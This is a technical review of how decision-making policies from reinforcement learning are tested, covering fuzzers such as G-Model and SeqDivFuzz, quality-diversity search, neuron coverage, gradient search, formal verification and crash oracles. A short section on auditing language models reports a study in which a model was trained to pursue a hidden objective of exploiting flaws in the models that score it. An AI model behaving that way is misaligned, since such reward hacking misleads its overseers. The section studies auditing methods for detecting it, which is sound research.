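In *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) generate test cases with a diffusion model instead of mutation. Later papers call this method G-Model. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. If it is trained on ordinary starting states, it should mostly produce valid ones, which is useful when validity is hard to write down as a rule.

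The method guides its search by the novelty of the termination state, the state in which an episode ends. Kang and colleagues first train the diffusion model on normal data, then fine-tune it with this novelty as the reward. The model gradually shifts towards generating starting states that lead to unusual termination states.

He and colleagues object that the final state leaves out most of what happened. A walker that stumbled three times and recovered may end in nearly the same posture as one that walked smoothly, and G-Model would treat the two episodes as near-duplicates. They also plotted crashes from a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The crashes G-Model found tended to start with agents near the edges of the permitted area, while those CureFuzz found were more spread out. A learned generator can evidently concentrate on one region of the input space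 even when it is rewarded for novelty.

#### SeqDivFuzz: stopping familiar episodes early

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz score an episode after it ends. SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, evaluates an episode while it is still running, to save simulation time. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through the same network to measure their similarity. The inputs are the current state sequence and a stored reference sequence, called a "golden" sequence. A procedure called k-voting uses the comparisons to decide whether to continue or stop the episode.

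Ending a repetitive episode after 50 steps instead of 300 could save five-sixths of the simulation. But an episode that looks familiar at step 50 can still end in a crash at step 200, and the fuzzer would miss it. The time saved also has to exceed the time spent on comparisons, which is difficult in a fast simulator.

#### Quality-diversity search: one seed for each kind of behaviour

Mazouni and colleagues aim to find many different kinds of failure, because they argue that a tester learns little from a hundred versions of the same crash. They adapt quality-diversity optimisation, a family of evolutionary algorithms that search for good solutions of many different kinds. Here, a "good" solution is a starting state from which the policy does badly.

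The tester first chooses a few numbers that describe how an episode went. For BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues use the walker's distance from the goal and the angle of its hull, both averaged over the episode. For a lunar lander, they use its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. In their main experiments, two such numbers define a grid of 50 by 50 cells.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites then tries to fill the grid. It mutates a start from the archive, runs an episode, and finds the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. If the cell is empty, the new start goes in. If the cell is occupied, the start with the lower cumulative reward stays. For each cell b, the search is looking for

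$$x_b^{*} = \arg\min_{x\,:\,b(x)=b} r(x),$$

where x is an initial state, b(x) is the cell its episode falls into and r(x) is the cumulative reward.

Starts compete only within their own cell, so one frequent type of failure can't fill the archive. But the final archive holds at most one start per cell, which makes it a poor record of crashes. A tester who wants all the crashes should log them during the search.

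Mazouni and colleagues also test Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and scores an episode by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours in the behaviour space. Its results depended heavily on the choice of descriptors, while those of MAP-Elites varied much less. On the walker, Novelty Search found about 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of descriptors and about 20% fewer with another.

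Designing those descriptors takes knowledge of the task. He et al. left a related tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because they lacked suitable features for their environments and the expertise to design them. In a later article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use repeated runs in a random environment to define a behaviour space that does not depend on the domain. This could remove much of the design work, but the repeated runs use up part of the test budget.

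### What guidance costs

Random testing spends nearly all its time running episodes that might reveal a crash. Guidance leaves less time for these because it requires extra episodes and computation between episodes.

#### Extra episodes

The pseudocode for MDPFuzz runs two episodes to estimate each seed's sensitivity, one from the original start and one from the perturbed start. The fuzzer has to run the original episode anyway, so an implementation can reuse that result and run only one extra episode per seed. This still halves the number of seeds that fit into the sampling phase. At 18 seconds per episode in CARLA, two hours is enough for 400 episodes, which covers 400 seeds without sensitivity estimates or 200 with them.

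Later, the overhead depends on how many mutants the fuzzer keeps, because it estimates sensitivities only for those. If it keeps a fraction q, it runs an average of 1 + q episodes per mutant, or 1.2 when it keeps a fifth of them. CureFuzz's robustness term also needs one extra episode for each seed it scores.

These episodes could also serve as tests, since a perturbed start might lead to a crash. In the published pseudocode, both fuzzers use only the reward or the final state from these episodes and never apply the oracle to them, though doing so would take almost no extra work.

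#### Time per novelty check

Pang and colleagues timed their density method against direct comparison on the driving task, using sequences of 100 states, each with 17 numbers. Direct comparison took 5.31 seconds with 100 stored sequences, 54.19 seconds with 1,000 and 156.87 seconds with 3,000. The density method took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number stored. With 1,000 stored sequences, a twelve-hour campaign could fit only about 800 direct comparisons, even if the episodes took no time.

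The baseline looks slow, however. It works out to about 54 milliseconds per stored sequence, which is a long time to compare two lists of 1,700 numbers unless the distance measure is elaborate. Better code would probably narrow the gap a lot, but the density method would still have the advantage of running in constant time.

Whether 0.25 seconds is cheap depends on the simulator. Next to an 18-second CARLA episode it adds about 1.4%. Random tests of the walker in Kang and colleagues' experiments took only about 0.1 seconds each, so a check of the same length would take two and a half times as long as the test. (The two measurements come from different computers, so this is only a rough comparison.)

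Mazouni and Gotlieb's results fit that pattern. They ran Pang and colleagues' code with and without the density calculation. In three of the four environments, the version without it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. In CARLA, it took 16 hours to run as many as the full version ran in 24. Pang and colleagues had described the overhead as small, but they also noted that guidance took a larger share of the time when they ran ACAS Xu and the three-agent game in a faster simulation mode.

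CureFuzz's novelty check is much quicker than MDPFuzz's. He et al. measured the analysis time per iteration, which excludes the interaction between policy and environment. CureFuzz took 0.011 seconds for the walker, against 0.970 for MDPFuzz, and 0.008 seconds for the reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA, against 0.855. The smallest saving was in the three-agent game, at 0.006 seconds against 0.033. The paper's text differs slightly from its table. The text puts CureFuzz's analysis time at up to 0.08 seconds and gives the average saving as 81.8%, which is the smallest of the five savings in the table.

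#### Tests completed in twelve hours

The number of tests that a method completes in a fixed time includes every source of overhead. Kang and colleagues ran all five methods and random testing for twelve hours on the same hardware, five times each, with these average totals:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 444,764 | 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 359,301 | 1,909 |
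| Quality-diversity | 453,012 | 131,919 | 2,175 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 100,906 | 2,380 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 87,379 | 2,217 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 7,413 | 2,067 |

CARLA runs so slowly that most methods complete nearly as many tests as random testing does. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz completes one test for every 60 that random testing completes, so the time it saves by stopping episodes early is tiny compared with its overhead.

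The low totals for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz have a second cause. Kang and colleagues report that both methods discard seeds aggressively and ran out of them within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on the walker. The CureFuzz pseudocode published by He and colleagues has no step that removes seeds, so the removal presumably comes from the implementation. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run on the walker, and each run began with 1,000 seeds, so the code most likely removes a seed once it has produced a crash.

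Even allowing for the early finish, CureFuzz took up to about 0.33 seconds per test on the walker, three times as long as random testing. The analysis time of 0.011 seconds is too short to explain the difference. Extra episodes for the robustness term probably explain part of it, and slower hardware for training the predictor may explain some of the rest.

The MDPFuzz row almost certainly describes a version that leaves out the original's density model and searches by reward and sensitivity only. Kang and colleagues used an updated version, citing Mazouni and Gotlieb's finding that a simpler fuzzer often does better than the original. The updated version ran 359,301 walker tests in twelve hours, or 0.12 seconds per test in total, while He and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds for the original's analysis alone.

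## White-box testing of neural networks and the case for doing without it

Black-box fuzzers find a policy's weak points by running it repeatedly. MDPFuzz, for example, runs an extra episode for every seed it keeps to measure how much a small perturbation changes the total reward. A tester who has the network's weights can calculate part of the answer, because the weights determine how each action responds to a change in the observation. Research on testing neural networks started with this kind of access, mostly to image classifiers, and produced measures of how many neurons the tests exercise, gradient searches for failing inputs, and formal proofs. The designers of black-box fuzzers argue that testers often can't use these tools, or that the tools are poorly suited to policies. These arguments are much stronger against proofs than against gradients.

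### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. For most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron is a small unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. The coverage of a set of tests X is

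$$\mathrm{NCov}(X) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|},$$

where N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. In their toy example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so its coverage is 62.5%. A picture of a face would activate some of the others and raise the total.

The reasoning behind neuron coverage comes from ordinary software, where a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never executes. A neuron outputs a number instead of simply running or not, as a line does, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as covered. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts any positive output. *DeepTest* (2017), which applies neuron coverage to self-driving networks, uses a threshold of 0.2 after scaling each output relative to the others in its layer.

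Later criteria record more than whether a neuron is on or off. One, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of a neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, a test that produces 3.1 covers the second section. A test that produces 12 falls outside the range, and a companion criterion counts it as a corner case. Surprise coverage compares a test's whole pattern of activations with the patterns from training.

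Most of these white-box criteria need only partial access to the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and sorted the criteria by what the tester must see. About 73% need some internal information, such as activations, but no weights or gradients. Another 14% need full access, and 13% use only inputs and outputs. A vendor could therefore make most coverage criteria usable by returning activations along with each action, without releasing the weights.

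### Gradient search for failing inputs

Training uses gradients with respect to a network's weights. A tester instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which that output changes as each number in the input changes.

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for an input on which they disagree, so that nobody has to label the right answer by hand. It starts from an input x that all the networks put in the same class c. It then picks one network j at random to become the dissenter, picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and tries to increase

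$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the dissenting network and coverage in the search. Each step moves x slightly along the gradient, subject to rules that keep the input realistic. One rule for images allows only uniform brightening or darkening. The search from that seed stops when the networks disagree.

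The tests covered 15 neural networks, including an image classifier with 94,059 neurons, and took about a second on average to find each failing input on a laptop. In one driving example, a network steers left for a photo of a road but right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same photo.

A tester without the weights can estimate the same gradient by querying the network once with the original input and once more after changing each input number separately. That takes 25 queries for the 24 numbers the walker policy receives, and 30,001 for a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. With the weights, computing the whole gradient takes roughly as much computation as two or three queries, whatever the size of the input. White-box access is therefore a modest advantage for the walker and a very large one for a car that drives by camera.

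### Does coverage help to find failures?

DeepXplore combines gradient search with neuron coverage, and most of its success probably comes from the gradient search. Full neuron coverage is easy to reach. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes a demonstration with handwritten digits in which 25 random images were enough for 100% coverage once the demonstrators had sampled small values for the neurons that stayed inactive.

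The empirical studies in Guo and colleagues' survey are also mostly discouraging. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and misclassification on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests to the generators' search for errors rather than to the coverage itself. Yang and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks exposed more errors than coverage-guided generators, and that raising coverage did not improve the model. However, when Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of error-revealing inputs, while coverage measured by criteria based on individual neuron outputs did not.

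There is far less evidence for reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues note that Trujillo and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage correlates with the rewards an agent earns. Such a correlation would be little help in judging coverage as a testing tool, because a tester wants to know whether inputs that raise coverage are more likely to expose failures. A good MountainCar policy, for example, might well earn a high reward by driving up the hill while using few of its neurons. Shi and colleagues addressed the tester's question more directly by measuring coverage of states and actions. They found that this coverage correlated negatively with reward, which suggests that the agent handles less familiar sequences badly.

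Pang and colleagues give several reasons for not using neuron coverage in MDPFuzz, apart from the access it requires. Neuron coverage criteria judge one input at a time, whereas an episode is a series of related inputs. A network also has a fixed number of neurons, while an episode can have any length. I expect a long episode to activate most of the neurons a policy ever uses, so coverage would hardly distinguish one long episode from another.

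 FalsifyAI, a tool for neural controllers, partly answers these objections by counting the neurons that stay active throughout a set time window.

### Formal verification

Coverage and gradient search can only find failures. Verification tries to prove that a region of inputs contains none.

Interval analysis is the simplest method to follow by hand. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose the tester wants to prove that y is never negative. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the method shows only that y lies between −0.5 and 1. This doesn't prove that y is never negative, because the method calculates the bounds without accounting for both neurons' dependence on the same x.

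Splitting the input range solves this problem. For x from 0 to 0.5, h₂ is zero and y lies between 0 and 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. Since y cannot be negative in either half, the proof is complete.

One split was enough here, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly. Halving each of the walker's 24 input ranges once gives 2²⁴ boxes, almost 17 million.

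#### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, or about 13,000 parameters. A ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, which a solver can check quickly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex considers a neuron's on and off states separately only when it has to, and it still needed hours or days for some properties. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

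Newer verifiers can handle much larger networks. The α,β-CROWN family, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can verify image networks with millions of parameters, though usually only for a local property, such as whether any tiny change to one particular image alters its class. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a proof needs, which also depends heavily on the size of the input region and on how many neurons can switch on or off within it.

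A typical ACAS Xu property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each such property covers a single decision, so a policy can satisfy many of them and still steer into a collision over 100 steps. Pang and colleagues' fuzzer tested networks of this type and found more than a hundred starting states that led to collisions.

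#### Proofs about whole episodes

To prove something about an episode, a verifier generally has to reason about the environment too. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe five techniques that differ a good deal in what they require:

| Technique | Weights | Model of the environment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
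| Statistical model checking | Not needed | Formal and executable | Gives statistical evidence, not certainty |
| Predicate abstraction | Needed | Formal | The tester must supply the predicates that group states |
| Interval analysis | Needed | Not needed | The tester must restate safety as rules about the network's outputs |
| Bayesian optimisation | Not needed | A simulator is enough | Covers episodes only up to a set length |
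| Mixed-integer programming | Needed | Linear, or approximately so | Covers a set length and scales badly |

Two of the five verification techniques treat the policy as a black box, so verification doesn't always require white-box access. Three of the techniques couldn't be used on a driving policy in CARLA, even if the tester had every weight, because there is no formal model of city traffic.

### The two premises behind black-box testing

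He and colleagues defend their choice of black-box testing for CureFuzz in a short passage, which amounts to this argument:

1. Deep networks may have millions of parameters, and this complexity "can make white-box testing overwhelming".
2. The internals are often unavailable in practice, for example when users reach the agent through a vendor's service.
3. Black-box testing is therefore realistic and practical.

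Each premise supports the conclusion on its own. The number of weights matters only if a tester has access to them, because the case for ignoring them then depends on how many there are.

#### Are the networks too large?

The agents in Kang and colleagues' comparison are small by current standards. The MountainCar agent has 134,000 trainable parameters, the walker 690,000 and the CARLA driver 1.5 million.

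Gradients are practical to compute for networks of these sizes. If a network uses each weight once, evaluating 1.5 million parameters takes about 3 million additions and multiplications, and computing the gradient with respect to the input roughly doubles that. Image-processing networks reuse their weights at many positions, which could multiply the work by a hundred or more. A hundredfold increase, to about 600 million operations, would still take a modern laptop well under a second, compared with 18 seconds for one random test in CARLA. DeepXplore was already handling larger networks on a laptop in 2017.

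Kang and colleagues describe white-box adversarial testing as usually time-consuming, but their experiments don't include a white-box method, so they have no measurement to support this. One of their examples, MARLSafe, uses the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient for each altered observation. Searching over many steps and episodes can still take a long time, but much of that time goes into simulation, which a black-box fuzzer must also run.

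There is little published evidence on larger networks. In Guo and colleagues' survey, the most frequently tested networks are the image classifiers LeNet, VGG and ResNet, and deep reinforcement learning gets little attention. Nine studies of coverage criteria measured running time, and only two measured graphics memory.

The premise is much stronger for proofs. The smallest agent in Kang and colleagues' comparison has ten times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and the largest has more than a hundred times as many. The CARLA agent also has a far larger input. The methods described above cannot produce a proof covering every possible observation of such an agent, although a proof about small changes to one observation may be feasible.

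No human can make sense of a million numbers, which is another possible meaning of "overwhelming," but neither a gradient search nor a verifier requires anyone to read them.

#### Are the internals unavailable?

Access to a network's weights depends on who is testing. Developers have them, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but customers of a vendor that keeps them secret do not. In the published experiments, the weights were usually available. Pang and colleagues, for example, took their walker policy from a public repository.

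A better reason for a developer to use a black-box fuzzer is convenience. Pang and colleagues ran the same tool on five models, including a camera-based driver, a set of aircraft advisories and a team of three agents, without writing code for each network's design. Testers can also keep using the tool when developers replace the network. These are good reasons to try black-box fuzzing first, but they don't show that it finds more failures than methods that use the weights.

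### Odd decisions seldom cause crashes

Pang and colleagues also object to earlier neural-network testing for a reason that would apply even if the weights were available. DeepXplore and similar tools report a failure when networks disagree or when a small change to the input alters the output, but a policy that makes a sequence of decisions often has time to recover.

Their demonstration uses a driving policy that won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. Two seconds into a run, they briefly changed its steering from almost straight (0.02) to clearly right (0.5). The car drifted, and the policy brought it back within a few frames.

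Their 1,000 runs with randomly forced steering, mentioned earlier, gave these results in full:

| Share of decisions forced | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% (one frame) | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

One forced frame caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, so the true collision rate is probably below about 0.3%. MDPFuzz caused collisions in nearly 5% of its tests of the same driver by changing only the starting traffic. The starting traffic it chose was therefore more dangerous than random interference with a tenth of the steering commands.

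The experiment is evidence against using inconsistency as the oracle, but much weaker evidence against white-box testing in general, since a tester with access to gradients can still record only collisions as failures. Random full-left and full-right commands also partly cancel out, while a deliberate attack could use gradients to choose the frames and directions that do the most harm.

### Where the gradient stops

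Ideally, a tester would differentiate the whole episode and learn directly how to change the start so that the policy fails. Pang and colleagues object that the transition function is often unavailable and can't be differentiated. The chain rule shows exactly what this blocks. For a deterministic environment, where T returns the next state itself, one step is

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, \pi(s_t)),$$

and its derivative is

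$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d s_t} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial T}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

The effect of the start on the final state is the product of these derivatives over all the steps. The tester can get only ∂π/∂s, the response of the action to the observation, from the weights. The other two terms describe the environment, and the tester can't compute the product without them. CARLA doesn't provide them, and in the walker's simulator the forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

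However, a tester can still see the policy's response at every step. The tester can use it to find observations where a tiny change produces a very different action, then run the episode to see whether the change leads to a crash. This would concentrate computationally intensive simulations on moments when the policy is fragile.

Many training methods also produce a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the current state. A tester who has the critic can follow its gradient towards starts with low expected reward and confirm the results in the simulator. The critic's estimates may be wrong, especially for unfamiliar states, and a vendor may not deliver it with the policy. For the walker, the critic's input at the start also lacks most of the terrain, which lies beyond the lidar's range.

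In MountainCar, the policy is the obstacle to using gradients. The equations of motion are smooth except at the limits on position and velocity, but the policy chooses among three discrete actions. A small change in position usually leaves the action the same, so the action's derivative with respect to position is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice switches. A tester with access to the network can instead differentiate the scores that determine the action.

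### STARLA: training data and action scores

STARLA uses those scores without opening the network. As a data-box method it also needs the training log, which places it between the fuzzers and the white-box tools. Zolfagharian and colleagues build the search in these steps:

1. Run the agent from 1,500 random starts.
2. Add episodes from training, with a preference for late ones because they resemble the finished policy more closely. If the log held four episodes, the last would have a 40% chance of selection and the first 10%.
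3. Group states with similar action scores, and train a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict failure from the groups that appear in an episode.
4. Run a genetic search for up to ten generations. It favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or uncertain choices of action.
5. Replay the most promising episodes and keep those that really fail.

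The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how fine the grouping in step 3 is. In the Cart-Pole task, a very fine grouping, with 195,073 groups, gave an accuracy of 63%, about the same as always predicting "no failure". Accuracy was 97% with 1,035 groups and 77% with four.

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of episodes. They did this once with the initial 1,500 episodes left out of the count, as if a third party had supplied them, and once with them included. A failure meant that the cart left its track or, in their modified MountainCar, that the car crossed the left edge.

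| Task and budget | Episodes | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, initial episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole, initial episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| MountainCar, initial episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| MountainCar, initial episodes counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The gains are statistically significant but modest, and the agents were easy to make fail. Random testing made the Cart-Pole agent fail in about a third of episodes, so the results are little evidence of how well the search finds rare failures. The comparison also doesn't include a version of STARLA without the training log or the action scores, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the additional access and how much from the genetic search.

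Counting episodes instead of time also favours STARLA. Its MountainCar runs took 65 minutes on average. In that time, random testing at the speed in Kang and colleagues' experiments would run about 57,000 episodes and, at the failure rate in the table, find some 7,500 failures. The hardware and agents differ, but random testing would still find more failures than STARLA on a machine five times slower. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may win in simple, fast environments, and they recommend their method for simulators where each episode is slow to run.

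### Audits of language models

The most developed case against relying on black-box access comes from work on large language models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss problems that the inputs they think to try don't reveal. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal representations, and fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also ask for information about more than the network itself, such as training data and documentation.

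*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with different levels of access to a model. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. With only four teams, this is closer to a case study than a measurement. The training data may also have helped the successful teams as much as the weights did, which would support data-box access as well as white-box access.

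These results apply only partly to control policies. The auditors had to discover an undisclosed objective and had no simple rule for recognising it. Someone testing a walker knows what a fall looks like and can run hundreds of thousands of episodes overnight, so they can learn more from behaviour alone. Methods that look for human-readable concepts inside a language model may also find few in a network that only sets four motor speeds.

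Gradients should be easier to use on a control policy than on a model that reads text. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker has to convert a smooth direction of change into a choice of words. Joint angles and lidar distances are continuous numbers, which an attacker can adjust directly along the gradient.

The auditors' argument applies most clearly to a failure with a rare trigger. Suppose a walker policy falls on only one of roughly a billion possible terrains and behaves normally on the rest. Twelve hours of random testing, or about 445,000 episodes, would have roughly a 0.04% chance of finding that terrain. A fuzzer's guidance wouldn't help, because the policy would show no sign of trouble on neighbouring terrains. With access to the weights, the tester would have something to examine besides successful episodes, though it might not reveal the trigger.

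## Testing without the environment's equations

A fuzzer does not need the transition function T because the simulator computes each next state. The fuzzer does need a description of which starts are fair, and a simulator that can be reset to a chosen start and is fast enough to run thousands of episodes.

Resets can fail without any visible error. Mazouni and Gotlieb found two such bugs in the released MDPFuzz code for the three-agent navigation game. The code stored a reference to the live starting state instead of a copy, so by the end of the episode the stored "start" had become the final state, with the agents already collided or finished. The code also computed the slightly altered starting states for the sensitivity measure but never loaded them. With both bugs fixed, the fuzzer ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time, presumably because episodes no longer started in final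 states.

The simulation speed testers need depends on how rare the failures are. If a policy fails from one random start in 10,000, random testing needs about 10,000 episodes to find the first failure, which takes 50 hours at CARLA's 18 seconds per episode. Simple environments can run much faster than real time. Pang and colleagues used a fast mode for ACAS Xu that simulated one second of flight in 6.36 milliseconds, so twelve hours of uninterrupted simulation would cover about 79 days of flying.

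### What a fuzzer misses by changing only the start

MDPFuzz changes only the initial state, so that each scene stays continuous. This restriction is less limiting than it seems in a deterministic simulator, where the initial state and the policy together determine everything that follows. A search over all possible initial states would therefore cover everything the policy can do in that simulator within an episode.

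It can still miss several kinds of failure:

- **Late failures.** Pang and colleagues stop each episode of their reinforcement-learning driver after 100 frames, or ten seconds. A collision in the eleventh second goes unrecorded unless the tester lengthens the episodes.
- **Events with no place in the test input.** The input for CARLA has no entry for another driver who brakes sharply six seconds into the episode.
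- **States the policy doesn't reach by itself.** If the walker never leans far backwards on any terrain, no test shows whether it could recover from a shove that left it in that position.

The last two matter most for a policy that will leave the simulator, since the real world supplies shoves and sudden braking.

### Reaching mid-episode states by playing to them

A tester can reach the middle of an episode without breaking continuity by playing a fixed list of actions from the ordinary start and then switching to the policy. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their method for safety testing has four steps:

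1. Run a depth-first search, which tries one action after another and backs up whenever the character dies, until some path reaches the goal. The successful path is called the reference trace.
2. Mark the boundary states, the points on this path where the search had to back out of a branch. At these points a wrong action can lead to certain failure.
3. Play the path's actions up to a boundary state, then let the policy act for 40 steps. The test fails if the character dies.
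4. Repeat each test ten times and record the fraction of runs that fail.

The search doesn't use the game's equations, but it has to allow for actions with random results. If the rarest result of an action has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence c is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the tester must repeat every action in every state 22 times. For p = 0.01 and the same c, the number rises to 230. The tester has to guess p, because determining it exactly would require the transition function.

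An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of these tests, and one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. Tappler and colleagues also started tests a few steps before and after each boundary state, which exposed failures at two points where the basic tests had found none.

The method saves simulation by concentrating it where mistakes are fatal. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster. Testers can also reuse the same action lists for every later version of the agent. However, the main experiments have no random-testing baseline, so the size of the saving is unknown. The search also needs a small set of possible actions. Even if the walker's four motors had only three speeds each, there would be 81 actions to try in every state.

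### When is a crash the policy's fault?

A crash shows a fault only if some other policy could have avoided it from the same start. In a deterministic environment, the start s₀ reveals a fault in policy π if

$$\mathrm{crash}(\pi, s_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \exists\, \pi' : \neg\,\mathrm{crash}(\pi', s_0).$$

The second condition is that the start is solvable. One successful run by any policy proves this, but failed runs can't rule it out, however many there are. This is the hardest part of testing without the equations, because a tester who can't reason about the physics has to find a successful run.

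#### The simulator's checks and hand-set bounds

Some simulators reject bad starting states. CARLA rejects abnormal vehicle placements, and it accepted all the mutated starts that Pang and colleagues generated. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the tested car can avoid a crash, so they also argue that it always can, because it begins at rest, the other vehicles won't cause a crash, and it can simply stay put. In one of the crashes they show, the policy accelerates from rest without steering and hits a fence five seconds later, which it clearly could have avoided.

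That argument fails under the stricter oracle that Kang and colleagues use, because a parked car never reaches its destination.

Testers can set limits on the test inputs by hand to keep the tasks solvable. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) did this for three tasks in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. In a parking task, no parked car may occupy the target space, and the car must start within a fixed rectangle. For a simulated humanoid, each joint position and speed must lie within 0.03 of its standard value. For a driving task, the track may not cross itself or turn by more than 170 degrees.

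Bounds like these take almost no computing time, but setting them well takes judgement, because they can be loose enough to allow impossible starts or tight enough to exclude fair tests. For instance, Kang and colleagues fix the car's starting velocity in MountainCar and give a car at rest on the valley floor as an example of an invalid start. But a good policy can get the car out from there by rocking it back and forth, and the standard task starts the car very close to that point.

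#### A second policy as the judge

As their main safeguard, Kang and colleagues count a crash only if an independent validation policy succeeds from the same start. Under random testing, the validation policies failed in 0% of episodes in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and in 2.5% in CARLA.

The rule discards real faults that the two policies share. Suppose neither CARLA driver learned to slow down for a lorry stopped just beyond a bend. Both hit it, and the rule treats the crash as unavoidable from that start, although a careful driver would have stopped in time. Shared faults are plausible when both policies learned in the same simulator, and they are worrying because replacing one policy with the other wouldn't fix them.

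The rule could discard up to about 35% of the crashes that random testing finds. The tested CARLA driver fails from 7.2% of random starts and the validation policy from 2.5%, so both can fail from at most 2.5%, which is about 35% of the driver's failures. If the two policies failed independently, the rule would discard only 2.5% of the crashes. The true figure is probably in between, because a start that is difficult for one policy tends to be difficult for the other. The 35% limit doesn't apply to a guided fuzzer, which looks for difficult starts. The 0% failure rates on the simpler tasks don't guarantee success on such starts either.

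A successful validation run also doesn't always show that the tested policy could have solved the same start. If the second policy receives a map of the surrounding traffic and the tested policy has only a camera, the start is solvable with the map but may not be solvable with the camera alone.

#### Further training

After the search, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training the agent on every failing start that each method had found, and in all three tasks it learned to succeed. This provides the missing successful runs without relying on a second policy being good enough.

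Training a validation policy normally takes the weights and the training code, which a customer with a sealed policy doesn't have. But any policy that avoids a crash proves it was avoidable, so the customer could train one of their own on the failing starts. That would take a lot of computation in CARLA, and it makes sense only for crashes that less demanding checks have left undecided. A tester who uses a validation policy should list those crashes separately instead of deleting them. A reference trace like Tappler and colleagues' can also settle some of them, because it contains actions that lead from each of its states to the goal.

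### When the same start gives different results

In a random environment, a starting state leads to a crash with some probability, rather than always or never, as assumed so far. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random parameters in simpler environments, so the same starting state always gave the same result, but they couldn't fully control CARLA's traffic.

Fixing the environment's random parameters narrows the test. In a lunar-landing task, these parameters also determine the shape of the ground, so fixing them left the fuzzer able to vary only the initial push on the spacecraft. A policy that crashes on other landscapes would pass. If the simulator accepts a random seed, a tester can avoid this by including the seed in the test input. Each test then repeats exactly, and the landscapes still vary between tests.

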